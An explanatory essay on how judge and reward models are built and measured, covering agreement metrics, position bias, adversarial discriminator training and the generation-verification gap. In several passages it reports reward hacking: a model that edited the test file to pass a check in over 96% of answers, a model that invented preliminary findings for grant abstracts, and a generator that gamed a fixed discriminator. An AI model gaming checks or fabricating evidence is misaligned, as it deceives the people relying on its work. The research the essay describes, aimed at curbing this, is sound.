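# Judging AI outputs beyond text: code, images, long reasoning, creative work and agents

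## What a judge model is and how its accuracy is measured

A judge model evaluates an output, usually from another model, as real or generated, right or wrong, or better or worse than another output. Developers use judge models to rank competing AI systems, choose among candidate answers, and provide a training signal for new models. Their main advantage is that they are faster and cheaper than human raters, and can evaluate thousands of outputs overnight.

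Most of what researchers know about judge models comes from tests on short written answers. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that the average output length in seven established test sets for judges ranged from 94 to 446 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Developers now also use judge models to assess computer programs, pictures, research reports, short stories, songs and the actions of software agents. Whether the results on short text carry over depends on what a judge model has to detect, which changes with the medium.

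Suppose a parent asks a model for an invitation to a six-year-old's train-themed party. If the model writes four lines of text, the judge has to check the date and address and assess the tone. If the model draws a card, the judge must also read the lettering in the image and notice if the locomotive has wheels on only one side. A web page with a reply form may look fine but fail when a guest presses the button. If the model writes a song, the guests' parents may well disagree about whether it is good. An agent, meaning a model that acts through other software, could send the invitations itself, in which case it matters a great deal who receives them.

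### Kinds of discriminator

A real-or-generated classifier estimates the probability that an item came from a person or a camera rather than a model. The item's quality should not affect this estimate, so a delightful invitation written by a model should still be classified as generated.

A reward model learns from human preferences to give an output a numerical score. Raters compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and training adjusts the model until the marked answers tend to score higher. The approach already extends beyond text. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, describes ImageReward, a reward model for generated images that learned from experts' preferences between images.

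A verifier checks whether an output is correct. It may be an ordinary program, such as a set of tests that runs the code in the reply, or a trained model. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *JudgeBench* that a reward model can also serve as a verifier when the question is whether a solution is right.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to score or compare outputs. A multimodal judge also takes images, audio or video. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual methods. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and grades it. The prompt can include a reference solution with either method, and many developers add a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Pairwise comparison picks up small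 differences that separate grades miss, but it requires more judgments, since comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 comparisons.

### From scores to preferences

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each output has a single score s, and the gap between two scores determines how often raters should prefer one output to the other:

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

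If the drawn card scores 2.0 and the plain text 1.0, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 will choose the card. With a gap of 3 it would predict 95, and with a gap of zero an even split. Scores of 102 and 101 would also lead it to predict 73, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same request.

Training makes the raters' observed choices as probable as possible. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalty for each pair as log(1 + e^(s(rejected) − s(chosen))). With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the card and 1.31 if the rater chose the text. Training on the second choice moves the two scores closer together. The formula doesn't account for why 27 raters in 100 chose the text, so the gap in scores is the same whether they were careless or wanted a plain invitation.

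### How researchers mark a judge

To test a judge model, researchers compare its verdicts with reference labels, which come from people or from a mechanical check. The simplest measure is the share of items on which the two match, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls percentage agreement. In *RewardBench* (2024), a test set for reward models, each item pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. The model is correct when it gives the chosen answer the higher score, so random guessing scores 50%. Most items in its successor, RewardBench 2, have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores only 25% on them.

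Raw agreement flatters a judge when one label dominates. If people call 90% of outputs acceptable, a discriminator that returns "acceptable" every time scores 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two sides actually agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each side uses each label. The lazy discriminator has p_o = p_e = 0.9, so its kappa is zero. On evenly balanced pairs, where p_e is 0.5, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70.

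When people grade outputs instead of picking winners, researchers usually report the correlation between their grades and the judge's. Spearman's correlation compares the two rank orders and runs from −1 to 1. A constant error doesn't affect a correlation, so a judge that gives every essay two marks more than the examiner still has a perfect correlation. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, a detailed rubric raised the correlation between the LLM judge's grades and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.62, but the judge still marked too generously.

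Pairwise comparison also needs a check for position bias, the tendency to favour whichever answer comes first (or second), which is done by swapping the answers and asking the judge again. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023 with pairs of near-identical answers, a deliberately hard case. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in 24%. To correct for the bias, they counted a win only when an answer won in both positions and called everything else a tie.

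Position bias has shrunk in the best models but has not disappeared. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) showed 21 LLM judges every pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from that by 0.2 percentage points, and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19. Qwen still scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability when the researchers reran the same items. High repeatability does not make a judge accurate, because a judge that always chose the first answer would also be perfectly repeatable.

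### MT-Bench and the harder tests that followed

LLM judges gained much of their early reputation from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from travel writing to algebra. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare them in pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of pairs, and people agreed with each other on 81%. The claim that LLM judges reach "over 80%" agreement, the same level as humans, comes from this study.

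Those figures leave out ties and pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict after the order of the answers was swapped. With them included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. GPT-4 and the raters agreed around 70% of the time when the two models being compared were about equally good and nearly always when one was far better, so a judge can get a high score from easy pairs.

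MT-Bench now barely separates old judges from new ones. In tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o, from May 2024, matched 83% of the human verdicts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, matched 85%. The same table gives Gemini a kappa of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the 34-point gap to chance agreement, but it looks too large for chance to explain. With three possible verdicts and a chance rate of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, while a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to roughly 67% agreement. The percentage excludes pairs that people called a tie. If the kappa includes them, as seems likely, ties account for most of the gap. The 67% is also very close to GPT-4's 2023 agreement rate with ties included.

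Progress has been much faster where answers are checkable. For JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues took hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, had GPT-4o answer each several times, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because both answers come from the same model, their style gives a judge little help in telling them apart. A judge had to pick the correct answer in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25% and always choosing the first answer would score 0%. GPT-4o scored 56.6% as a judge, and the reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort, scored 80.9%. Norman and colleagues scored single verdicts on the same benchmark and reported 67% for GPT-4o and 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

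RewardBench 2 was another attempt to make the test harder, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 90.3 on the original and 75.8 on RewardBench 2, excluding its section on ties. Some of that drop occurs because the judge must pick the correct answer over three wrong ones instead of one. If it has a 90% chance of getting each comparison right, and the comparisons are independent, it will get all three right only 73% of the time.

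Predicting preference remains hard in short text. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 21 LLM judges on 17 collections of paired answers, nine of them labelled by people. The judges matched the labels 66% of the time on average. That average includes some very small models, and part of the shortfall may reflect disagreement among people rather than failure by the judges. On 21 pairs that the researchers picked because models disagreed about them, seven human raters agreed with each other only 58% of the time.

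### The agreement ceiling

Suppose that each pair has a truly better answer, and that each rater independently identifies it with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². The agreement between them is therefore

a = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If two raters agree on 75% of pairs, p, the chance that a rater picks the better answer, is about 0.85. A perfect judge always picks the better answer, so it would agree with one of these raters about 85% of the time. This is the agreement ceiling, the highest score a judge can reach against labels on which people disagree. Using the majority vote of several raters as the label raises the ceiling, because some of their mistakes cancel.

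| Agreement between two raters | Perfect judge against one rater | Perfect judge against the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 85% | 94% |
| 81% | 89% | 97% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

The 81% row is the MT-Bench case. GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time, more often than the raters agreed with each other but less than the 89% a perfect judge would reach. The same algebra implies that GPT-4 is right on 94% of those pairs and a single rater on 89%. I would treat these two figures with caution, because the algebra holds only if the judge and the raters make their mistakes independently. If both are too easily impressed by long answers, they will agree more often without judging more accurately.

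When some pairs are harder than others, a perfect judge can score lower for the same rate of agreement between raters. If half the pairs are obvious to everyone and raters guess on the other half, two raters again agree 75% of the time, but a perfect judge now also scores 75%, because it can't predict random guesses. So the formula gives the most a perfect judge could score, and the real limit may be lower.

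The largest assumption is that a true label exists. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, argue that subjective criteria may have no single correct rating. In one of their datasets, six people graded how well programmers' notes described changes to code, and the grades for nearly half the notes spanned at least two points of a five-point scale. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern among LLM judges. When 19 of them compared two home-workout plans, they split 8 to 11 over which was better, although all 19 found the same plan more specific and nearly all found the other more insightful. They differed over how much each quality should count, which an answer key cannot settle.

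He and colleagues propose a way to evaluate a judge without a true label. They set aside each rater in turn, measure how well that person agrees with the median of the others, and check whether the judge agrees with that median equally well. On three sets of software-related ratings, the best judges from the original studies fell below this human baseline overall.

### Three senses of "generalises"

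A judge that does well on one test may "generalise" in three quite different ways, and evidence for one says little about the others.

Calibrating an automatic checker with human labels may work in a new medium. In *Do NOT Classify and Count*, Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on short stories and pictures. For the pictures, they asked image generators for a set number of animals. People found the right number in 5 of 100 images from one generator, Stable Cascade. Across 10,000 of its images, one checker passed about 10% and another passed none. In both media, a checker's error rates also changed from one generator to the next, so the researchers recalibrated each checker with 100 human labels per generator.

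Even for text, the evidence suggests that a judge may not stay accurate on outputs stronger than those it was tested on. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues trained judges on answers from current models and found that most struggled with answers from newer models but had less trouble with answers from older ones. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt their pairs with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger reasoner than GPT-4o, Claude's own accuracy as a judge fell from 64% to 45%.

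Finally, a judge model's score may serve as a training target. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 track how useful a reward model is for picking the best of several finished answers. The scores were a less reliable guide to training. Results could drop sharply when the reward model and the model being trained came from different model families, so the top scorer on the benchmark was not always the right choice. Training also pushes a model towards whatever raises the score, and past some point the score can keep rising after real quality has stopped improving, a problem known as over-optimisation.

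## Two targets for a discriminator: human-likeness and quality

Before developers train a model on a discriminator's score, they have to decide what the score should measure. Whether a person could have made an output is a separate question from whether the output is good. For example, a parent in a hurry might write a party invitation with the wrong date, which would be useless to the guests even though a person wrote it.

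The *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Discriminators*, by Awad, Iyer and colleagues, describes a programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that tests for human-likeness. Some teams build generators whose output should pass for human work, and others build discriminators that try to detect it. A generator could therefore do well with holiday photos that are convincing but badly framed.

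Several recent training methods try to improve quality by training for human-likeness. They reward a model when a discriminator mistakes its work for an expert's. Whether this makes the work better depends on how the expert's work differs from the model's.

### The best possible real-or-generated classifier

The mathematics comes from generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. The method trains two models against each other: a discriminator learns to tell real items from generated ones, and a generator learns to fool it. Let p(x) be the probability that a person produces the text x, and q(x) the probability that the model does. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of each kind, the best possible estimate of the chance that x is human is

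D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The best classifier calls a text human whenever D(x) is above ½, which happens when p(x) is larger than q(x). It is therefore right with probability ½ Σ max(p(x), q(x)), which simplifies to

accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV, where TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap.

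Suppose that 10% of human texts and 60% of model texts end with a question, that this habit is harmless, and that the texts differ in no other way. A text that ends with a question gets D = 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, and any other text gets 0.9/1.3, or about 0.69. The classifier correctly labels 60% of the model's texts and 90% of the human ones, so it is right 75% of the time. This accuracy doesn't measure the quality of the texts. Three independent habits with the same frequencies would raise it to 83%, so a classifier can identify a long, excellent text as a model's from a few small habits.

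Fooling the classifier is an equally poor guide to quality. Accuracy falls to 50% only when p and q are identical, so the model must write bad texts as often as people do. A model that never misspells words is easier to detect, because people sometimes do.

Human-likeness and quality can diverge, as an experiment with grant proposals shows. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B against a discriminator to write abstracts for US medical research grants, given only the title. People who had a biomedical PhD, or were studying for one, then compared a real abstract with a generated one and tried to identify the generated one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time, up from 44% before the training. Abstracts from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both much stronger models, fooled them only 27% and 37% of the time.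 As training went on, Qwen's abstracts also began to cite preliminary findings in support of their hypotheses. The model had no findings to cite, so it invented them, and such inventions can make an abstract look more like a real one.

### Why discriminators have returned

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, has worked best where a program can check the answer. No program can check a poem or a research plan, but good examples of both are plentiful. The simplest way to use them is imitation, which trains the model to reproduce each example word by word. Another way is to train a discriminator on the examples to recognize expert work, then use its judgment as the reward. The model can then work out its own approach to an answer.

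The discriminator may learn shallow cues such as length or punctuation. Bou and colleagues argue that the contest can move the discriminator beyond these cues. For example, once the model ends only 10% of its texts with a question, the formula gives D = ½ for that habit, so it no longer helps the discriminator. The discriminator then has to find some other difference, perhaps a deeper one.

This works only if the discriminator keeps learning. Bou and colleagues also tried a fixed one, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to pick the real research abstract from each pair. They told it in the prompt that the real abstracts were all medical or biomedical. The generator's reward kept rising, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. When the discriminator trained alongside the generator, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical and ended up about as varied as they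 were at the start.

### RARO step by step

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduced a method of this kind called RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), in which one language model plays both roles.

1. As the writer, the model takes a request from a collection of expert answers, reasons about it and writes its own answer.
2. As the discriminator, it sees the request with both answers, reasons again, and either picks out the expert's answer or declares a tie.
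3. The discriminator earns 1 point for finding the expert's answer and, in the mathematical tasks, 0.55 for a tie.
4. The writer earns 1 point if the discriminator picks its answer instead, and 0.6 for a tie.
5. Training makes the high-scoring behaviour in each role more likely, and the cycle starts again. Half of the discriminator's comparisons use answers from earlier rounds.

With these rewards, the discriminator gains by naming a winner only when it is more than 55% sure. In one run it ended up declaring a tie about 70% of the time. Removing the tie option lowered the smallest model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 41.3% to 38.6%, and removing the old answers lowered it to 35.4%. Without them, the writer cycled through a fixed set of tricks, which worked again once the discriminator had forgotten them, and the discriminator eventually called everything a tie.

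On tasks with checkable answers, a discriminator can replace much or all of the checker. Bou and colleagues used a separate, often much larger discriminator that scores one answer at a time. The checker supplied the reward only in the comparison runs.

| Task | Imitation | Discriminator as reward | Checker as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle: make 24 from four numbers (Cai and colleagues) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
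| Mathematics problems, largest model (Cai and colleagues) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Four-digit multiplication (Bou and colleagues) | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Chemical formula from a molecule's structure (Bou and colleagues) | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

The discriminator has a small lead in multiplication partly because Bou and colleagues trained with it for longer than with the checker. In the chemistry task, plain imitation beat both. Even so, the results are impressive for a method that receives no information about which of the model's answers are correct.

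They are also the most favourable case. A product has one right answer and every reference answer is right, so a correct answer is identical to the reference, and the discriminator can judge only correctness, not human-likeness. In the make-24 puzzle, the "expert" was GPT-5 rather than a person.

To train models to write poetry, which has no single right answer, Cai and colleagues took about 40,000 published poems and had GPT-5 write a short request that each poem could answer. GPT-5 was also the only judge, with no human readers involved. It preferred the largest model's poems to the published ones in 25% of comparisons, up from 1.2% before training, while training by imitation reached 5.9%.

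Training was also less steady on poetry. The rewards of both roles fluctuated, as did the score on held-out requests, although that score rose overall. Cai and colleagues leave open whether the fluctuations reflected several equally good styles or instability. They add that the discriminator may prefer very different answers at different points in training, and that they found it hard to extract stable criteria from its explanations.

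This gives reason to doubt that the discriminator was measuring poetic quality. The published poems stayed the same, so a measure of their quality should have stayed roughly the same too. A real-or-generated classifier has to change, because D(x) depends on q(x), which changes with the writer. Cai and colleagues describe the discriminator as choosing the better answer, but training rewards it for identifying the expert's answer.

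### Combining a discriminator with a check

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use the discriminator only for what a checker misses. Their reward is a product:

reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks. Among the answers that pass, those that look more human earn more.

They first tried this on bug fixing, with short Python programs and human-written repairs. A model trained on the tests alone learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. The combined reward raised the share of working repairs from 50% to 65%, about the same level as with the tests alone, and kept the edits about as small as the human ones. The discriminator alone also produced small edits but didn't improve accuracy. A working repair can look much like a broken one, and telling them apart requires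 working out what the program does.

In a second experiment, the model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in code, but it could also pass the check by editing the test file. When Damani and colleagues took a model that had learned to imitate the reference answers and trained it further on the check alone, it cheated in more than 96% of its answers. With the combined reward, cheating rose briefly early in training and then fell to about 1%, and the share of puzzles actually solved rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating probably fell because it had become a sign that the model had written the answer.

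The arithmetic is the same as for the harmless question at the end of a text. About 10% of the reference answers in this experiment cheated, so if 60% of the model's answers cheat, a cheating answer gets a D of about 0.14. The discriminator penalises cheating because it is less common among the reference answers than among the model's. If 60% of the reference answers had cheated too, the discriminator would not have penalised it.

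Short stories have no correctness check, so Damani and colleagues instead used whether an LLM judge preferred the generated story to a human one. A different judge, GPT-5.5, preferred the resulting stories to the human ones 22% of the time, up from 2%. Training on the first judge's preference alone did slightly better on this measure, but more than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones.

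When the discriminator read full stories, it relied heavily on their length, which varied widely in the model's stories during training. The researchers instead gave it short descriptions of the stories' plot, style and tone, which worked better. This put some human judgment about quality back into the method, since someone had to decide which differences from human stories should count.

### When judges prefer the model's prose

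All these methods assume that the expert's work is better, but LLM judges often disagree. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, removed one section from a published computer science paper, such as the abstract or the conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and as judge. The judges compared each pair of versions in both orders and preferred the model's section 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judge instead scored each version against a rubric that GPT-5.6 had helped design for that paper, the model's section scored higher every time.

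The sample was small, apparently 52 sections from 13 papers, since 33 and 44 out of 52 give exactly those two percentages. With 52 independent sections, the lower figure would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 75%, and four sections from one paper are not really independent. The 100% result is much harder to explain by chance.

Li and colleagues then looked for rubrics that would rank the human versions above the model's. In their method, RL-XAR (Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics), one model writes a rubric for each paper and a judge scores both versions against it. Another model reads the scores and the judge's reasons, then revises the instructions for writing rubrics to raise the human version's score relative to the model's. Li and colleagues developed the instructions on eight papers and tested them on five others. On those five, the average score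 for the human versions rose from 3.4 to 5.0 out of 10, while the average for the model's versions fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

The first rubrics were checklists of a paper's claims and results, so sections that crammed in the whole paper scored well and human authors lost points for details they had deliberately left out. Under the revised instructions, the judge should give the most weight to whether each section keeps to its own purpose, and should treat a well-chosen omission as a strength.

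The researchers next trained Qwen3.5-27B to score well on the new rubrics. In blind comparisons, human readers preferred the trained model's paper sections to the original model's by 16 to 2, and its story continuations by 19 to 1. The readers were the researchers, who judged sections of their own papers, so they were experts on the content but not neutral about the method. These results show that training improved a mid-sized model. However, the readers never compared either version's text with the human original, so the results don't establish whether the published sections were better than those by Opus or GPT-5.6.

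### Is the expert's text really better?

Papers are published for their research, and many important ones have clumsy abstracts, so Li and colleagues chose their 13 papers from 400 by asking another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to rate the writing. The evidence that these sections are well written is therefore an LLM's judgment, which is awkward in a study of how LLM judges get writing wrong. They had better evidence for stories, where they relied on Nobel and Pulitzer prizes, and for encyclopedia articles, where they relied on Wikipedia's own quality review.

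There is some reason to think the judges were wrong about the papers. When the researchers read sections blind, they complained that the untrained model produced a miniature of the whole paper, full of unnecessary numbers. The first rubrics had rewarded this fault. But this needs a more direct test, in which independent experts compare the published section with a leading model's version without knowing which is which. If they often preferred the model's version, some of the judges' supposed errors would be correct.

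### Quality or marks of authorship?

A rubric that ranks human text first may measure quality, or only how recognisably human the text is. The revised instructions call for a rubric that measures quality, but the score they maximise is the gap between human and model text, which either kind of rubric could widen.

The rubrics seem to capture more than authorship. Li and colleagues compared human papers of high, medium and low writing quality with sections by GPT-5.6. The human papers outscored the GPT-5.6 sections by 1.39 points in the high-quality group, 0.95 in the medium group and 0.37 in the low group. A rubric that only recognised human authorship would give all three groups about the same lead. However, the rubrics were tuned on the papers that a model had rated most highly, so this evidence is weaker if a model's ratings also defined the quality groups.

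On the stories, training on the rubric raised Qwen's score from 2.8 to 8.2, on a scale where the human author's text gets 10. Its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human text, and its paragraphs became fewer and longer. Across twelve countable features like these, the trained model was slightly less like the human authors than before, so imitating their surface habits does not explain the higher score.

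Other evidence suggests that the rubrics are narrower. Li and colleagues repeated the paper-writing procedure after the first round of training to find their model's remaining faults. On the second rubric, eight of the ten models they tested scored above the human originals, including Qwen before any training. If a rubric captured good writing in general, the ranking should not shift so much because one model had changed. The rubric seems to reflect the particular faults of the model it was tuned against.

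The rules can also be too strict. One set of revised instructions limits an abstract to broad claims and penalises exact results. The abstract of *Escaping the Verifier* gives the size of the improvement on each of its three tasks, so it would lose marks for some of its most useful information. This rule might suit someone trying to recognise typical human abstracts, but not a reader deciding whether to open the paper.

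A better test would compare texts by the same kind of author. Researchers could apply a learned rubric to pairs of human texts, such as an early draft and an editor's improved version, and check whether it scores the one that expert readers prefer higher. They could do the same with pairs of model texts. A rubric that detected only signs of human or model authorship would do no better than chance on either kind of pair.

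### Once models surpass the experts

Li and colleagues repeat their procedure until it no longer finds a gap between the human and the model. A real-or-generated classifier reaches this point when p equals q and D is ½ for every text. Every answer then gets the same reward, and the model writes, at best, as well as the experts.

The method can do harm where the model is already better than the experts. If the model's explanations are clearer, for example, clarity becomes a sign of model output, and a classifier will penalise it. Optimising a rubric to rank the human text first also favours penalising clarity, and may produce good-sounding criteria that reward the experts' weaknesses.

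Rubrics have one advantage over a classifier, which is that a model can score higher on them than the expert. If a rubric rewards economy, a model can beat the person it learned from by being more economical. After training, Qwen scored 11.3 on the first paper rubric, where the human originals score 10. No reader has checked whether its sections are better than the originals or only fit the rubric more closely.

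A separate check also lets a model go beyond its examples. With the product reward of Damani and colleagues, a model can fix bugs that no programmer in the collection could fix, as long as the tests can detect a working repair and the edit still looks like a programmer's. Without such a check, developers can raise the standard by choosing better references, which don't have to be made by humans. They could use the best of many model outputs, but someone would have to identify the best ones.

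## Whether judging is easier than making

The argument for expecting judge models to work in any medium is that checking an answer is easier than producing one, whether the answer is text, a picture, a song or a program. By this argument, a judge model can keep up with the model it judges, even as that model improves.

The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges outputs and how well it produces them. But researchers use the term for several different effects, and evidence for one is often only weak evidence for the others.

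### Three reasons why checking might be easier

One reason to think judging is easier than making comes from the theory of computation. Suppose a driver must visit each of 50 towns once and return to the start, using only certain roads. Mathematicians call such a route a Hamiltonian cycle. A program can check a proposed route in about 50 steps by confirming that every town appears once and that a road joins each town to the next. Finding a route can take far longer. Problems whose solutions a program can check quickly form the class NP, and those it can solve quickly form the class P. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, in which case some solutions are easy to check but hard to find.

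This reasoning applies to programs that run an exact check. A language model that reads the route and answers "correct" may not have run the check.

Judging can also be easier because a model has less to learn. To tell good invitations from bad ones, it has to learn only the boundary between them, whereas to write one it has to learn which words follow which throughout the text. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, add that a verdict is usually a single choice between true and false, while an answer is a long series of choices, any of which can go wrong. How much easier the verdict is depends on how plausible the wrong answers are, since rejecting "banana" as the capital of France takes less knowledge than rejecting "London".

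The remaining reason is that recognition can be easier than recall, which is why people often recognise a name they couldn't remember. Davidson and colleagues looked for the same effect in eight open models by teaching them 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to confirm the facts before they could state them. This gap appeared early in training and usually closed later. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the gap reopened because the models' ability to state the invented facts declined faster than their ability to confirm them.

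After training that changed a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as correct. So a model can produce the right answer and fail to reject a wrong one.

The gap also appears in much larger models. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When shown a score, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected altered ones 88% of the time, an average of 84%. Part of this gap comes from guessing, which gets 50% on a yes-or-no question and almost nothing on a basketball score. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 100, the 84% becomes 68, and the gap shrinks from 34 points to 18.

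### Discrimination, verification and generation

Whether judging is easier also depends on what the judge has to do. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, define three tasks:

- **Discrimination:** given a question and a set of options, exactly one of them correct, pick the correct one.
- **Verification:** given a question and a single answer, decide whether the answer is correct.
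- **Generation:** given only the question, produce a correct answer.

Discrimination in this sense is much narrower than what a discriminator does in general. It corresponds to pairwise comparison of a right answer with a wrong one.

Anyone who can verify can also discriminate, by checking each option and picking the one that passes. The reverse does not hold, because a perfect discriminator relies on the guarantee that one option is correct and has no way to reject a wrong answer given on its own.

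A model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than chance without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the options alone. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge where guessing scores about 10%. On MMMU-Pro, which asks about images, it scored 51% without seeing the image or the question. The wrong options evidently looked different from the right ones. A judge model can exploit similar differences when it compares two outputs, so high accuracy on pairs doesn't show that it can verify either one.

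Chandak and colleagues measured all three abilities in Qwen models on MMLU-Pro and on competition mathematics. Discrimination was by far the easiest, while verification was almost as hard as generation. Verification was hard partly because the scoring was strict. A model earned credit only if it accepted the correct option and rejected every wrong one, so a single mistake lost it the whole question, as on RewardBench 2.

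### When checking is harder than making

If a question has exactly one correct answer, generating that answer is at least as hard as verifying it, because anyone who can generate it can check someone else's answer by comparing the two. Someone who can only verify answers would have to search through candidates until one passed, which could take an enormous number of attempts.

This changes when many answers are correct. If one in 20 possible answers is right, someone with a verifier could find a right one by guessing at random, in 20 attempts on average. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts, where a larger board is easier to hit but its exact edge may still be hard to trace.

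Their example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. The task is to produce two graphs that differ. A generator can draw one with three lines and another with four, but a verifier has to handle any pair. For example, a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, and every point has two neighbours, so counting points, lines and neighbours doesn't distinguish them. The verifier has to notice that the hexagon is in one piece and the triangles are not. Differences can be much harder to find in larger graphs, and with ten points there are already about 3.6 million relabellings.

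A task with many correct answers can still be easy to check. There are infinitely many odd numbers, but anyone can recognise one from its last digit. The difficulty of checking depends on whether a simple rule separates right answers from wrong ones.

As the graph example shows, a judge has a real disadvantage because it has to assess whatever it receives, while a generator can stick to cases it knows. For example, a web designer can use the one layout that reliably works on phones, but a reviewer has to work out whether an unfamiliar layout will.

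### Verifying without being able to generate

If checking were impossible without the skill to produce, judges would be of little use on hard tasks. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that one kind of reward model doesn't need that skill. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, training changes those probabilities, and the change can serve as a score:

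r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability of answer y to request x before training, π(y|x) is the probability afterwards, and β is a positive constant. An answer scores well if training made it more likely, even if it is still very unlikely.

Suppose that before training, all the correct answers to a request together have a probability of one in a trillion. Multiply each correct answer's probability by 10, leave the wrong answers alone, and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. Every correct answer now scores higher than every wrong one by β ln 10, so the model is a perfect verifier. Its chance of generating a correct answer is still only about one in 100 billion. More generally, the theorem states that a model can separate correct from wrong answers by a margin δ even when

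π(correct | x) ≤ π_ref(correct | x) × e^(δ/β)

In the example, δ is β ln 10, so the last factor is 10. If correct answers were too rare to find by sampling before training, they may still be too rare afterward, even if the model verifies perfectly.

The theorem shows that such a verifier can exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one. To test whether training can, Razin and colleagues trained a small model, Pythia-1B, on pairs of routes through a graph, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. On new graphs, the model gave the true cycle the higher score 99.3% of the time, yet it never generated a correct cycle. Every pair contained a correct route, so the test measured only whether the model could tell the correct route from the incorrect one, but it still shows that a model can learn to do this without learning to generate correct routes.

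Razin and colleagues also found that reward models of this kind rely heavily on the exact words of an answer. When they paraphrased or translated the answers in a set of general chat preferences, these models usually ranked them less accurately than standard reward models did. A judge may therefore be nearly perfect on one kind of output and much worse when the same content appears in a different form.

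### Does the gap extend to creative work?

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, argue that the gap in difficulty between making and judging is larger in creative writing than elsewhere. A writer has to search a vast space of possible stories for a good one, while a judge only has to assess the story it receives. The writer's story also has to be new, which rules out familiar solutions and makes the search longer.

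Researchers found evidence of a gap between judging and making when they let Qwen3 models choose among their own stories. GPT-5.2 judged the chosen stories better than single attempts. The researchers also trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the original model's comparisons between its stories. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time, so the comparisons must have contained useful information about quality, although some of it came from the 13 criteria the researchers supplied.

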